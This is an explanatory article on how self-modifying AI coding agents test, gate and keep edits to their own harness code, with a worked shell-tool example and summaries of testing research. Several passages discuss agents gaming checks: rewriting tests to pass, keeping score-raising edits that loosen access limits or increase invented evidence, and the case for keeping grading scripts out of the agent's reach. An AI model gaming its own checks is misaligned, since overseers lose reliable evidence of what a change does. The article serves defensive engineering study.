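# Regression suites in self-modifying AI agents: how an agent can test, select and keep changes to its own code

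## Self-modifying agents, regression tests and selection

A self-modifying AI agent is a program that uses a language model to edit the software it runs on, then continues working with the edited version. Most such agents are coding agents, which read files, run commands and change programs for a user. An agent is itself a program, so it can use the same skills on its own source files. An edit may help, do nothing, or break something that used to work. Software engineers have long used regression tests to catch such breakage, rerunning them after every change to check that earlier behaviour still works. A self-modifying agent can do the same by writing tests for each ability it gains, adding them to a suite, and accepting later changes to its own code only if the whole suite still passes.

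### The model and the harness

A language model only generates text, so surrounding software must open files and run commands for it. Engineers call this software the harness, though some authors prefer "scaffold". The harness prompts the model, runs its tools and manages its context, which is the text the model receives at a given turn. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, split the harness into four editable parts. The first assembles the context and compresses old history so that it fits. The second controls how many turns the agent may take, when it breaks out of a loop and when it hands a subtask to a second agent. The third, the action interface, converts the model's output into shell commands and file edits. The fourth runs tests or other checks before the agent may stop.

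Changing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, takes a training run, while the harness can be changed in a text editor. Most research has focused on the parts that are easier to change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 108 methods, of which only 14 mainly update weights. The other 94 change things like memory, skills, tools and harness code.

Changing only the harness can improve an agent's performance greatly on some tasks and much less on others. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model GLM-5 revise its own harness while its weights stayed the same. Its pass rate rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several applications, but by only 3.5 percentage points on a set of bug repairs in real code repositories.

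### Changing the product and changing the agent

Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own harness, skills or prompts. Almost none of the code changes a coding agent makes are of this kind. Fixing a rounding error in a payroll program, for example, leaves the agent itself unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues write the agent after $t$ rounds of change as $A_t$, a bundle of its assets (memory, skills, tools, context), its architecture (harness and workflow) and its weights. Running $A_t$ on a task yields a piece of software, a record of what the agent did, and feedback such as test results. From the record and the feedback the agent can propose a new version of itself, $\tilde A_{t+1}$, and then

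$$A_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\tilde A_{t+1} & \text{if the proposal is accepted}\\ A_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They count a system as self-evolving only if the change touches an identifiable part of $A_t$, comes from the system's own coding experience, persists into later work, and improves that work. By this standard, a system that searches for better algorithms without changing its own code does not qualify, no matter how good the algorithms are.

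The improvement condition is harder to test than the others. Passing the payroll tests is evidence that the payroll program works, but it provides very little evidence about whether a note the agent saved for itself during the job ("check rounding first") will help or mislead it next month. Finding out requires comparing the agent's later work with and without the note.

### One round of the loop

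Suppose an agent's harness contains a shell tool, a function that passes text commands from the model to the operating system, waits for each to finish and returns the output. The function sets no time limit on a command. If the model starts an installer that stops to ask a yes-or-no question, the command never finishes because nobody is there to answer, and the agent hangs until its time for the whole task runs out.

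The agent begins a round by reading the records of past runs. It might find, for example, that several runs failed with the same hang, and propose stopping any command after 60 seconds and returning a message that says so. It makes the edit in a copy of its own code. The version now in use is the incumbent, and the changed copy is the candidate. The agent then runs tests on both. A rule called the gate determines from the results whether to accept the candidate, send it back for repair, or reject it. An accepted candidate becomes the incumbent for the next round. If the candidate is rejected, the agent deletes the copy and keeps a note of the attempt.

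Real systems make edits of about this size. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the loop in *Self-Harness* kept an edit that takes effect when a run reaches 50 tool messages. The harness then sends the model a message saying that it appears to be stuck and should summarise its evidence, take the smallest remaining step and run one check. To find such edits, Zhang and colleagues ran the incumbent on a set of tasks and grouped the failures by cause. They then asked the same model for several small, distinct edits, each with a written statement of the failure it addresses and what it might break. They tested every candidate on the tasks behind those failures and on held-out tasks whose records the model never saw. To be kept, a candidate had to do no worse than the incumbent on either set and better on at least one.

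### Regression tests, worked on the shell tool

The 60-second limit fixes the hang, but it also kills a three-minute software build that the old tool ran without trouble. This is a regression, which means behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. A regression suite is the stored set of tests that every later change must pass, so that earlier behaviour is preserved. Suppose the agent has three tests for its shell tool.

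| Test | Incumbent, no limit | Candidate, 60-second limit | Repaired candidate, limit of 60 silent seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command waits for a typed answer; the tool must return a time-out message within 65 seconds | fails | passes | passes |
| A command prints one word; the tool must return that word | passes | passes | passes |
| A three-minute build prints its progress; the build must finish | passes | fails | passes |

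The test with the waiting command is a fail-to-pass test, which fails before the change and passes after it, so it records the new behaviour. The test runner needs its own clock, or the test would hang along with the tool. The other two are pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the change and must still pass after it. The first candidate fails the build test. The agent repairs the edit so that the clock restarts whenever the command prints something, and the repaired version passes all three tests.

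Both labels come from work on product code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of real bug reports, from about 90,000 code changes in 12 Python projects. Among other filters, they ran each candidate change's tests with and without the rest of the change, and discarded any case in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. Each has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that older functions still work, so most of the checking concerns things that nobody meant to change. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) explains that a repair counts only if it passes the tests that reveal the issue "while preserving the existing regression tests".

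In a self-modifying agent, a test's label can change over time. Once the repaired shell tool becomes the incumbent, the waiting-command test passes before every later change, so it becomes a pass-to-pass test. The suite grows with the agent because each new ability adds a test that later changes must pass. If a later edit removes the time limit, the test added with the repair will fail.

But the old tool could correctly run a three-minute calculation that prints nothing until its last line, and the repaired tool kills it. This is also a regression, and the repaired candidate passes because no test runs a long, silent command. If the agent often runs such commands, the new version is worse than the old one, and the suite has produced a false acceptance.

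### Who decides that an outcome is right

Every test needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the outcome is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues sort oracles by where their verdicts come from, and each kind can be used to test the shell tool. The verdict can come from a written specification, such as "returns within 65 seconds". It can also come from an earlier version of the program, if the agent runs the same quick command through the old and new tools and compares the outputs. Some faults can be recognized without a specification, such as a crash, which is wrong in almost any program. When none of these oracles is available, a person has to judge the result.

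A self-modifying agent always has an earlier version of itself to use as the oracle, and this works for pass-to-pass tests. It doesn't work for the behaviour the agent set out to change, because the old tool hangs forever on the waiting command. The oracle for a fail-to-pass test has to come from somewhere else, and in a loop without people it is usually the agent's own idea of what the new behaviour should be.

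Barr and colleagues also define two properties that an oracle can lack. Let $G$ be an ideal oracle that is always correct, and $D$ the oracle in actual use. $D$ is sound if everything it accepts is correct ($D(a)\Rightarrow G(a)$) and complete if it accepts everything correct ($G(a)\Rightarrow D(a)$). An oracle that checks only whether the tool returns within 65 seconds is unsound, because a tool that returns at once without running the command would pass. An oracle that requires the exact wording of the time-out message is incomplete, because it would reject a good candidate whose message differs by a comma. An agent can therefore keep harmful changes if its oracle is unsound and lose improvements if it is incomplete. Barr and colleagues note that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

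### Artificial selection of code

The loop above resembles selective breeding, which farmers used to improve cattle for centuries without knowing how heredity works. Both depend on variation, inheritance and selection. In the loop, variation comes from the model's edits. Inheritance comes from version control, software that stores every version of a set of files, so each new version of the agent is an exact copy of its parent except for one edit. Selection comes from tests that someone chose. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) similarly describes this line of research as populations of agents that evolve through "persistent, heritable edits" to their scaffolds.

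The analogy with cattle breeding is inexact in some respects. Mutations in cattle occur regardless of what the farmer wants, whereas the model reads a log of failures and edits the code to fix one of them. Unlike a cow, an agent can also pass on what it learned during its working life. Version control keeps every earlier version usable, so a bad lineage wastes only the time it took to discover it.

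The division of control carries over much better. Shah and Kathrotia state the task of improving a harness $h$ as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{h}\ \mathbb{E}[R_x(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le B_{\text{tok}},\qquad G_{\text{val}}(h,h_0)=1.$$

Here $R_x(\tau)$ is 1 if an outside checker passes the agent's run $\tau$ on task $x$ and 0 if not, $C(\tau)$ is the amount of text the model processes during the run, and $B_{\text{tok}}$ is the budget for it. The gate $G_{\text{val}}$ equals 1 only if the changed code runs and the new harness does no worse than the starting harness $h_0$ on held-out tasks. The agent can change only the harness $h$. Whoever runs the selection controls everything else in the formula, including the choice of tasks and the model's weights. *Self-Harness* follows this pattern closely. People fixed the evaluator, the split of the tasks and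 the acceptance rule, and opened a single file of harness settings for editing, while the model chose which failure to address and how.

When an agent keeps changes that raise its test scores, it can also keep their harmful side effects, because the scores don't quite measure what people want. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists some likely examples. A new way of retrieving documents may raise a benchmark score and also increase the amount of invented evidence. A description of the agent's tools that takes less compute to process may loosen the limits on what the agent may touch. A new checking step may raise the pass rate by accepting vaguer solutions.

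An agent that writes its own regression tests does part of the breeder's job, because it helps decide which changes to its code are kept. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach, so that it cannot pass a test by rewriting it. This is easy for a benchmark that people supplied, but harder for a suite that grows out of the agent's own work, because the agent must be able to add tests without being able to change or delete them later.

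### From proof to tests

Programs that rewrite their own methods are older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules and carried the changes forward. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that EURISKO relied heavily on its user for selection, which meant judging the results and removing bad rules by hand.

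*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) removes the need for a person by requiring a proof before each rewrite. A Gödel machine starts with a program for acting in the world, a formal description of its own hardware and code, and a utility function, usually the expected sum of future rewards. Part of the program searches for code that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that running this code now yields higher utility than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the code, which may also rewrite the proof search itself. Leaving the machine as it is includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. Judged by its axioms and utility function, the machine therefore never accepts a small gain that would rule out a larger one.

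The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. As Schmidhuber acknowledges, this is partly due to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The practical obstacle is that nobody can write down axioms implying that a 60-second limit on shell commands will make a particular language model better at fixing bugs.

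Researchers in genetic improvement, meanwhile, relied on tests rather than proofs to check that a changed program still worked. *Genetic Improvement of Software* (Petke, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2018) surveys two decades of this work, which uses automated search, nearly always an evolutionary algorithm, to find better versions of existing programs. The search recombines and alters pieces of a program's code, runs each variant, and keeps those that do best on a measure such as speed, memory or energy use. Automated program repair took the same approach to bugs, but its patches have often passed the tests without fixing the fault.

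Language models then replaced the cruder editing step. In *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* (2024), Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues at Meta proposed that a model generate candidate code and a series of filters discard any candidate that breaks existing properties or brings no measurable improvement. They kept a human engineer as the final reviewer.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the short step of applying such a loop to the agent's own code. Both used benchmark scores in place of proofs and kept an archive of earlier versions to build on. The field has grown quickly since, with Zhou and colleagues counting 25 methods from 2025 and 75 from 2026, the third quarter still incomplete.

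Giving up proof made self-modification practical but left tests as the only check on a change. A proof covers every situation that the axioms describe, whereas a test covers one command on one machine with one expected result. A case such as a long calculation that prints no output enters the suite only after someone has lost one. This leaves three questions. The first is whether an agent can write tests strong enough to specify a new ability, including the parts it did not think about while making the change. The second is whether such tests can decide which changes to keep, since they must distinguish a real improvement from a lucky run, and the agent has something like an incentive to pass. The third is whether, even if those decisions are nearly always right, the loop can run for hundreds of rounds without losing old abilities or accepted gains, and with a suite that remains practical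 to run.

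## Writing tests for a new capability and measuring their strength

A test for an agent's new ability is quick to write, but it is useful only if its expected result is right and a broken tool would fail it.

### The procedure, worked on the shell tool

The agent should begin before it edits anything, because a test written after the edit tends to copy whatever the edit does. For the shell tool the steps are:

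1. State the new behaviour. The agent must not hang when a command waits for an answer that nobody will give. The agent also writes down what has to stay the same, for example that slow builds still finish.
2. Write a test, here the one with the command that waits for typed input, and confirm that it fails on the incumbent.
3. Edit the tool in a copy, and confirm that the same test passes on this candidate.
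4. Run the old suite on the candidate and repair whatever the edit broke, as with the three-minute build.
5. Plant small faults in the repaired tool, one at a time, and rerun the tests. A fault that makes no test fail marks a gap.
6. Store the test, together with the statement from step 1, where later versions of the agent can run it but not change it.

The statement in step 1 should give the purpose of the change, which is easy to confuse with a summary of it. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) gives the example of a very similar edit whose summary is "Added a 5-second timeout to the external API call" and whose purpose is to keep the application from hanging when the API stops responding.

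In step 2, the test has to fail because the old version lacks the new capability. A misspelt import also makes a test fail on the old version, and the test will pass on the new one as soon as the agent corrects the spelling. The agent should therefore check that the failure message shows a missing answer from the tool.

### Planting faults

Coverage here is the share of the tool's executable lines that the tests run. Suppose the repaired shell tool has 20 such lines and the three tests run 18 of them, for a coverage of 0.9. The other two lines handle output that is not valid text. Coverage only shows that a line ran, so the tests might still pass if the line were wrong.

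To measure how strong its tests are, the agent makes copies of the tool, called mutants, with one small fault in each. A mutation program can produce them automatically, for example by turning a "greater than" into a "less than" or by changing a number or a returned value. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

Suppose the agent plants ten faults and the tests catch eight. One mutant never restarts the clock when the command prints something, so the build test fails. Another returns an empty string in place of the output, so the one-word test fails. Two mutants survive. One returns the time-out message but leaves the command running in the background, and the other reports the stopped command as having finished normally. The mutation score is 0.8, and multiplying it by the coverage gives a single measure of the suite's quality:

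$$0.9\times 0.8=0.72.$$

Each surviving mutant points to a missing check. The time-out test could also check that the command's process is gone and that the tool reports a failure. These checks would raise the mutation score to 1.0 and the quality to 0.9 without covering any more lines. A fourth test, with invalid text as output, would cover the last two lines. Some mutants don't need a test. Changing the time limit from 60 to 61 seconds, for example, makes no practical difference, so a score slightly below 1.0 may be as good as a perfect one.

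Planting faults takes time because every mutant needs its own run of the tests. With a one-minute test and a three-minute test, ten mutants would take about 40 minutes. The agent can avoid most of this by making the time limit configurable and setting it to one second in the tests.

But even a quality of 1.0 would not reveal that the repaired tool wrongly kills a long calculation that prints nothing until its last line. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to the code's present behaviour, so it does not catch a mistake already in that behaviour.

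One way to reach such cases is to derive the planted faults from the purpose of the change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has a language model list the ways an attempt at the change could go wrong. The system builds each error into a copy of the old code, writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the copy, and then runs the test on the real change. For the shell tool, one obvious risk is that a time limit will stop slow commands that are working properly. A test for this risk would run a slow, silent command, and it would fail on the repaired tool. At Meta, the method produced at least one such failing test for 7.9% of the code changes, against 4.0% for a version that did not use the change's intent.

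### Where the expected result comes from

The easiest source of a test's expected result is the code being tested. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 20 methods that use language models to write oracles, the checks that decide whether a result is correct, and 60% of them give the model the code of the function under test. A test written this way may record a bug as correct. For example, if the shell tool reports stopped commands as finished, a model that reads the tool's code may write a test that requires stopped commands to be reported as finished. The test will then fail when someone fixes the bug.

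Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past code changes to three large Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted faults in them. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code and the faulty new code and wrote a test, revising it for up to six turns until it passed and ran the changed lines. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code, with these results across the three projects:

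| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Effect of the test | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | records the fault as correct | 8.4–16.9% |
| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| passes | passes | does not distinguish the two | 41.4–69.5% |
| fails | fails | is wrong about both | 15.9–37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error. Between 83% and 91% of such tests still enforced the faulty behavior at the end of the studied history, which covered up to 49 later changes.

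Part of the cause is that most generators keep a test only if it passes on the code the model sees, and a test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault. In this experiment, all the revealing tests still failed after six turns, so an ordinary generator would have discarded them. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest treating such a test as a sign of a possible fault in the code. Their faults were artificial and their model was a small one from 2025, so the exact rates may not carry over to a stronger model, but keeping only passing tests would discard revealing tests whichever model wrote them.

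The same danger arises in step 3 of the procedure. If the new test fails on the candidate, the agent can repair the tool or rewrite the test, and rewriting the test is often easier. The agent should change the test only if the test contradicts the statement from step 1.

Tests detect more faults when their expected results come from a description of the task rather than from the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models solve short programming tasks and collected wrong solutions whose faults were hard to detect. Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone, in a fresh session, detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code. Tests written from both the description and the code detected only slightly more faults than tests written from the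 code alone.

Neither line coverage nor the number of tests explains the gap. Average line coverage was above 95% for every model under both ways of working. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had the code and had to verify its own answers, and 4,374 when it had only the description, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Konstantinou and colleagues think the gap probably comes from the quality of the expected results. A self-modifying agent should therefore write the test in a session that contains the description of the new behaviour but none of the new code.

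An agent that has the code can still write expected results without relying on it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) kept only the inputs from a generated test and had the model write a new expected result from the task description. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five models a written requirement and no code, and found that their expected results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. The study covered only ten bugs.

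A description also has gaps. "Returns a message within 65 seconds" does not specify what should happen to the stopped command, so a test based on it will miss a process left running. A detection rate of 25% still means that three in four faults went undetected, although the experiment used faults chosen to be difficult.

A model can also take an expected result from similar programs in its training data. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made small changes to the behaviour of thousands of short programs and had eight models write tests for the changed versions. One program counted the distinct strings in a list until a change made it skip the last string. Given ten different strings, it now printed 9, but the model's test required 10. About a fifth of the 119,163 tests for the changed programs failed, and over 99% of the failing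 tests passed on the original program.

Haroon and colleagues count these tests as errors because they treat every change as a new requirement, whereas Charoosaei and colleagues would count them as successes because every change in their experiment is a fault. In both experiments, the test passes on the original code and fails on the changed version. The experiments differ in whether somebody wanted the change, and neither version of the code contains that information.

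The safest expected result is one that the agent can verify outside the code under test. For example, a test could have the shell tool sort a file whose correct order is known, or create a file and then check that it exists. The test can also check the operating system's list of processes to confirm that a stopped command has ended. An agent can also take verified results from records of its past runs, but these cover only the cases that somebody has verified, and they can include details, such as the date of the run, that make a correct tool fail later.

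Tests derived from code are still useful because the agent wants to keep most of its existing behaviour. *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates tests from existing code, keeps those that pass, and uses them to improve written descriptions until a model can rebuild the code from the descriptions alone. The code is the right oracle here because the goal is to reproduce what it does, and the same is true of most pass-to-pass tests.

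### How well agents write such tests

Coding agents often write test files without detailed instructions, but many of these files would be of little use in a regression suite. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models on 500 bug repairs from SWE-bench. All six ran in mini-swe-agent, a minimal open-source harness whose prompt recommends testing edge cases and leaves other decisions about testing to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 2.4% of its attempts and Kimi K2 Thinking in 97.6%, yet GPT-5.2 fixed more of the bugs (71.8% against 63.4%). The test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. Print statements help the agent see what the program is doing, but they cannot stop a bad change later because they don't fail when a value is wrong.

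Chen and colleagues found that prompts encouraging or discouraging test files changed the number of repaired bugs by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, a difference that was not statistically significant. They measured only whether the agent fixed the bug at hand. A stored regression test helps with later changes, so an agent judged one task at a time has little reason to write one.

When the instructions do ask for regression tests, agents usually succeed. *TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) takes its tasks from the histories of 152 open-source Java projects, using code changes that came with a change to the tests. The 59,950 candidate records yielded 746 tasks in which the agent writes new tests and 509 in which it updates old tests that the change has broken. A new test counts as a success only if it passes on the new code and fails on the old. An updated test has to pass on the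 new code.

Four agents each had a target budget of $3 per task. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Gemini CLI (with Gemini 3.1 Pro) both succeeded on 77.5% of the test-writing tasks. Gemini CLI did best on the updating tasks with 74.6%, narrowly ahead of Claude Code. The other two agents paired the same models with SWE-Agent, an academic harness, and failed on up to 14% of tasks because the harness produced no usable edit.

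The most common failure in writing new tests was redundancy. Between 17.4% and 19.9% of the tests passed on both the old and new code, while at most 2.7% failed to compile or failed on the new code. The prompt asked for tests that would fail on the old code but told the agents to run them only on the new code. Running each test on the old code as well, as in step 2 of the procedure, would expose every redundant test without having to judge what is correct. In the updating tasks, the main failure was a test that still failed on the new code, which happened 19% to 24% of the time.

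Wang and colleagues also planted faults in the changed lines. The agents' new tests caught 55% to 57% of them, slightly more than the developers' own tests did. Requiring tests to fail on the old code and pass on the new is therefore a low standard, since both the agents' and the developers' tests met it but missed over 40% of the planted faults.

Two further results matter for an agent that tests every change to itself. Success in writing new tests fell gradually on more recent code, perhaps because the models had seen less of it in training, and an agent's newly edited harness is very recent code. Some agents also did much worse on a limited budget. With a limit of $1 per task, the share of test methods on which Claude Code succeeded dropped from 70.6% to 44.2%, while Gemini CLI's share fell by less than two percentage points.

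### TESEARCH: a search for small, strong suites

A gate runs the suite on every proposed change, and the model has to read the failures, so a good suite should be small as well as strong. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Small but Mighty*, built a system called TESEARCH to find such suites for existing Python modules. It measures quality as in the worked example above. If a suite $T$ has coverage $c(T)$, mutation score $m(T)$ and $s(T)$ tests, its quality is

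$$q(T)=c(T)\,m(T),$$

and TESEARCH returns the suite with the fewest tests among those of the highest quality it has found.

Larger suites usually score higher, so a search that keeps only the best suites overall soon loses all the small ones. Subtracting a penalty for size causes the opposite problem, because nearly empty suites survive just because they are small. TESEARCH avoids both problems by dividing suites into size bands and comparing each suite only with others in its band.

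The search starts with a language model writing a few test suites without any instruction about size. The typical size of these suites sets the scale for the size bands, each about 1.22 times as wide as the one before. The smallest band starts at the number of public functions in the module, which discourages the model from putting all its checks into one very large test.

Each later round aims at one band. TESEARCH picks the band $k$ with the highest score

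$$\sum_j p_j(k)\,\bigl(\hat Q_j-\lambda z_j\bigr)+\frac{c_e}{\sqrt{n_k+1}}.$$

Here $p_j(k)$ is the chance that a request aimed at band $k$ produces a suite in band $j$, and $\hat Q_j$ is the recent average improvement from suites that landed in band $j$. $z_j$ runs from 0 for the smallest band to 1 for the largest. In the last term, $n_k$ counts the requests aimed at band $k$ and $c_e$ is a constant. This term favours bands that the search has rarely tried. The weight $\lambda$ on size stays at zero until the best quality so far reaches a set threshold and then grows as that quality improves, so the search looks for quality first and small size afterwards.

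The chances $p_j(k)$ are necessary because language models don't count reliably. A model asked for 20 tests may write 22. TESEARCH keeps a running estimate of this error and corrects for it. If a model writes about 10% too many tests, TESEARCH requests 18 to get 20.

The model then receives the module's source code, with separate marks for lines that no test runs and planted faults that no test detects. It also receives two earlier suites, the nearest in size below the target and the nearest above, with the better one last. The model is prompted to compress or extend the better suite to the target size. TESEARCH runs and measures the new suite, then files it under its actual size. Within each size band, TESEARCH keeps every suite that no other suite beats on both coverage and mutation score. The search stops after 50 calls to the model.

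Cheng and colleagues compared TESEARCH with other methods on 129 modules from real projects, giving each model-based method the same number of calls. They measured the final mutation scores on faults the search had not used.

| Model | TESEARCH: quality | Tests | Best other method: quality | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 38.6 | 0.831 (OpenEvolve) | 51.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.976 | 29.1 | 0.895 (GEPA) | 67.2 |
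| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.908 | 36.3 | 0.838 (beam search) | 52.6 |

OpenEvolve and GEPA also use a language model to evolve better candidates, while beam search keeps the five best suites at each step. Without the pressure to keep suites small, TESEARCH lost no more than 0.06 in quality, but its suites grew to 1.5 to 2.9 times as large.

These suites are very strong by the standard of the Java tests above, although the two sets of planted faults are not comparable. But their expected results come entirely from the code, because the prompt tells the model to work them out by reading the source and requires every test to pass on the module as it stands. A TESEARCH suite therefore records in detail what a module does, including its bugs.

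### The suites as a gate for an agent's rewrites

Cheng and colleagues tested the suites as a gate using eight modules of mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.4 rewrote each module 64 times, following instructions from a fixed list of common goals such as lower latency or shorter output. Half the instructions asked for an edit that preserved behaviour, and each of the others described a way the same sort of edit could go wrong. For example, one pair asked the model to store a function's result for reuse, either where the result never changes or where it depends on the clock.

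Two people checked whether each rewrite did what its instruction asked. After this check, 470 rewrites remained, of which 217 changed behaviour and 253 did not. The gate rejected a rewrite if it failed any test that the original module had passed. The table shows the share of behaviour-changing rewrites that each suite rejected.

| What the module does | Behaviour-changing rewrites | Repository's own tests | TESEARCH suite |
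|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's main loop | 17 | 53% | 59% |
| Runs shell commands | 25 | 72% | 92% |
| Reads the model's tool calls | 29 | 28% | 55% |
| Reads actions written as text | 25 | 4% | 56% |
| Marks text for reuse by the model's cache | 29 | 17% | 41% |
| Flattens messages into text | 35 | 6% | 60% |
| Calls the model and tracks cost | 38 | 3% | 42% |
| Merges settings | 19 | 58% | 95% |
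| All eight | 217 | 25.3% | 59.9% |

The repository's tests mostly check that a module does its main job. A suite built to catch planted faults also checks small details, such as a separator, a default value or the type of error that a function raises. These details matter in a harness because other code or the model reads the output. The TESEARCH suites rejected 10 of the 253 harmless rewrites, a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, while the repository's tests rejected none. Each decision took 3.5 seconds on average and required no model calls, so an agent could make one for every edit it considers.

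Even so, 87 of the 217 behaviour-changing rewrites passed the stronger gate. The trial tested single decisions on rewrites produced for the trial, so it provides no evidence about how the agent would perform after a series of accepted changes or how often a real agent makes each kind of edit.

The instructions also defined in advance what counts as a change of behaviour. They count a time-out as a harmless edit if it reports expiry as a failure. Under that rule, the first shell-tool candidate would seem harmless, even though it killed a three-minute build.

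A more serious limit is that all the behaviour-changing rewrites in the trial were mistakes. A self-modifying agent also changes its behaviour on purpose, since a harness that behaves the same as before can be faster or tidier but cannot solve new problems. A suite derived from the old code cannot distinguish these deliberate changes from mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 100 rewrites, of which 50 preserve behaviour, 30 improve it and 20 damage it, and the gate rejects improvements and damaging rewrites at the same rate. It would reject 2 of the harmless rewrites, 12 of the damaging ones and 18 of the improvements. So 20 of its 32 rejections would be wrong, and 8 damaging rewrites would still get through.

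### Telling wanted changes from unwanted ones

A fail-to-pass test provides part of what the old code cannot, because the agent can require it of any candidate that is supposed to do something new. To decide what to do when an old test fails on the same candidate, the agent also needs the statement from step 1.

If the statement lists the tested behaviour as something to preserve, the failure is a regression and the agent should repair the candidate. If it lists the behaviour as something to change, the old test is out of date and the agent should update it. If it doesn't mention the behaviour, the case is harder, and the agent should judge the failure by the purpose of the change. Suppose an old test runs a calculation that prints nothing for two minutes, and the repaired shell tool kills it. This fits a summary of the edit ("stop commands after 60 silent seconds"), but it is a regression,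 because the edit was meant to stop commands that wait for an answer nobody will give, and the calculation was not waiting for one.

*Testora* (2025) automated this kind of judgement for ordinary software. It generates tests that give different results before and after a code change, then has a language model compare the difference with the developers' description of the change. ORION, a system Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) present in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, first turns the description into separate lists of preserved and changed behaviour, then writes tests and runs them on both versions. Fixed rules decide the clear cases. For the rest, a language model answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a different return value violates the preserved behaviour.

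One of their cases comes from yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos. A developer added a check to make the program skip dead links to embedded videos and try another source. The check passed the link in the wrong form, so it rejected working links too. Tests that covered only the new behaviour, skipping dead links, would have passed. ORION's list of behaviour to preserve included downloading working videos, and a test for this passed on the old version and failed on the new one.

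Fu and colleagues tested ORION on 154 real code changes, half of which had caused a regression. Using the model DeepSeek-Chat-V3.2, ORION found 64% of the regressions, and 59% of its alarms were correct. Testora found 23% with the same model. Without the lists in the test-writing step, ORION found only 26%, so most of its advantage depends on stating the intended behaviour before writing the tests. Even with the lists, only half of the alarms that involved both preserved and changed behaviour were correct.

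An agent has an advantage over these systems because it can write the statement itself before it makes the edit. If it writes the statement afterwards, it can describe any accident as intended, which makes the statement useless as a check. *From Code Review to Code Critique* withholds the changed code from the model that predicts the intent behind a change, for much the same reason.

Human developers can also say whether a change in behaviour was intended. Becker and colleagues sent engineers at Meta 41 messages asking this about tests that passed on the old code and failed on a proposed change. The engineers confirmed 8 real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures, and needed only a few minutes to dismiss an intended change. A loop that runs without people must either rely on its own statement of what the change was meant to do or treat the failure as a regression and lose some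 improvements.

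## Accepting, repairing or rejecting a change with a fixed suite

The simplest rule is to accept a rewrite only if every test in the suite passes. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sketches a loop that applies this rule to functions that call a language model. The loop needs a function $f$, a test suite $T$ and a second function $g$, which asks a model for a replacement for $f$.

1. Run $f$ on $T$. If every test passes, leave $f$ alone.
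2. If some tests fail, give $g$ the code of $f$ and the failed tests, and get back a new version $f'$.
3. Run $f'$ on all of $T$. If every test passes, $f'$ replaces $f$. Otherwise $f$ stays. Then return to step 1.

The model is used only in step 2, so it does not judge whether its own proposal is good enough. The accepted version is code, which runs the same way on every call, whereas a lesson saved as a note helps only if the model reads and follows it.

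The loop would block the first bad edit to the shell tool and might then get stuck. The old tool fails the test with the waiting command, so $g$ proposes the 60-second limit. That version kills the three-minute build, so the old tool stays in use. In the next round $g$ again receives the old tool and the waiting-command test, because step 2 passes on only the tests that $f$ failed. $g$ gets no information about the build that its last attempt broke, so it may propose the same limit again. The loop also has no maximum number of attempts. Qi and colleagues ran no experiment on the loop, so there is no evidence of how often it would get stuck this way.

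### From past runs to checks

An agent can get past this problem if the gate reports which checks the candidate broke and returns it for repair. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that does this with tests that persist from one version to the next. The system, SRT, controls which changes enter a library of skills. A skill is a stored recipe that the agent looks up when a task needs it. It contains a description, instructions or helper code, and notes on when to use it and what it depends on. A separate program proposes changes to the skills, while the agent's language model stays the same throughout.

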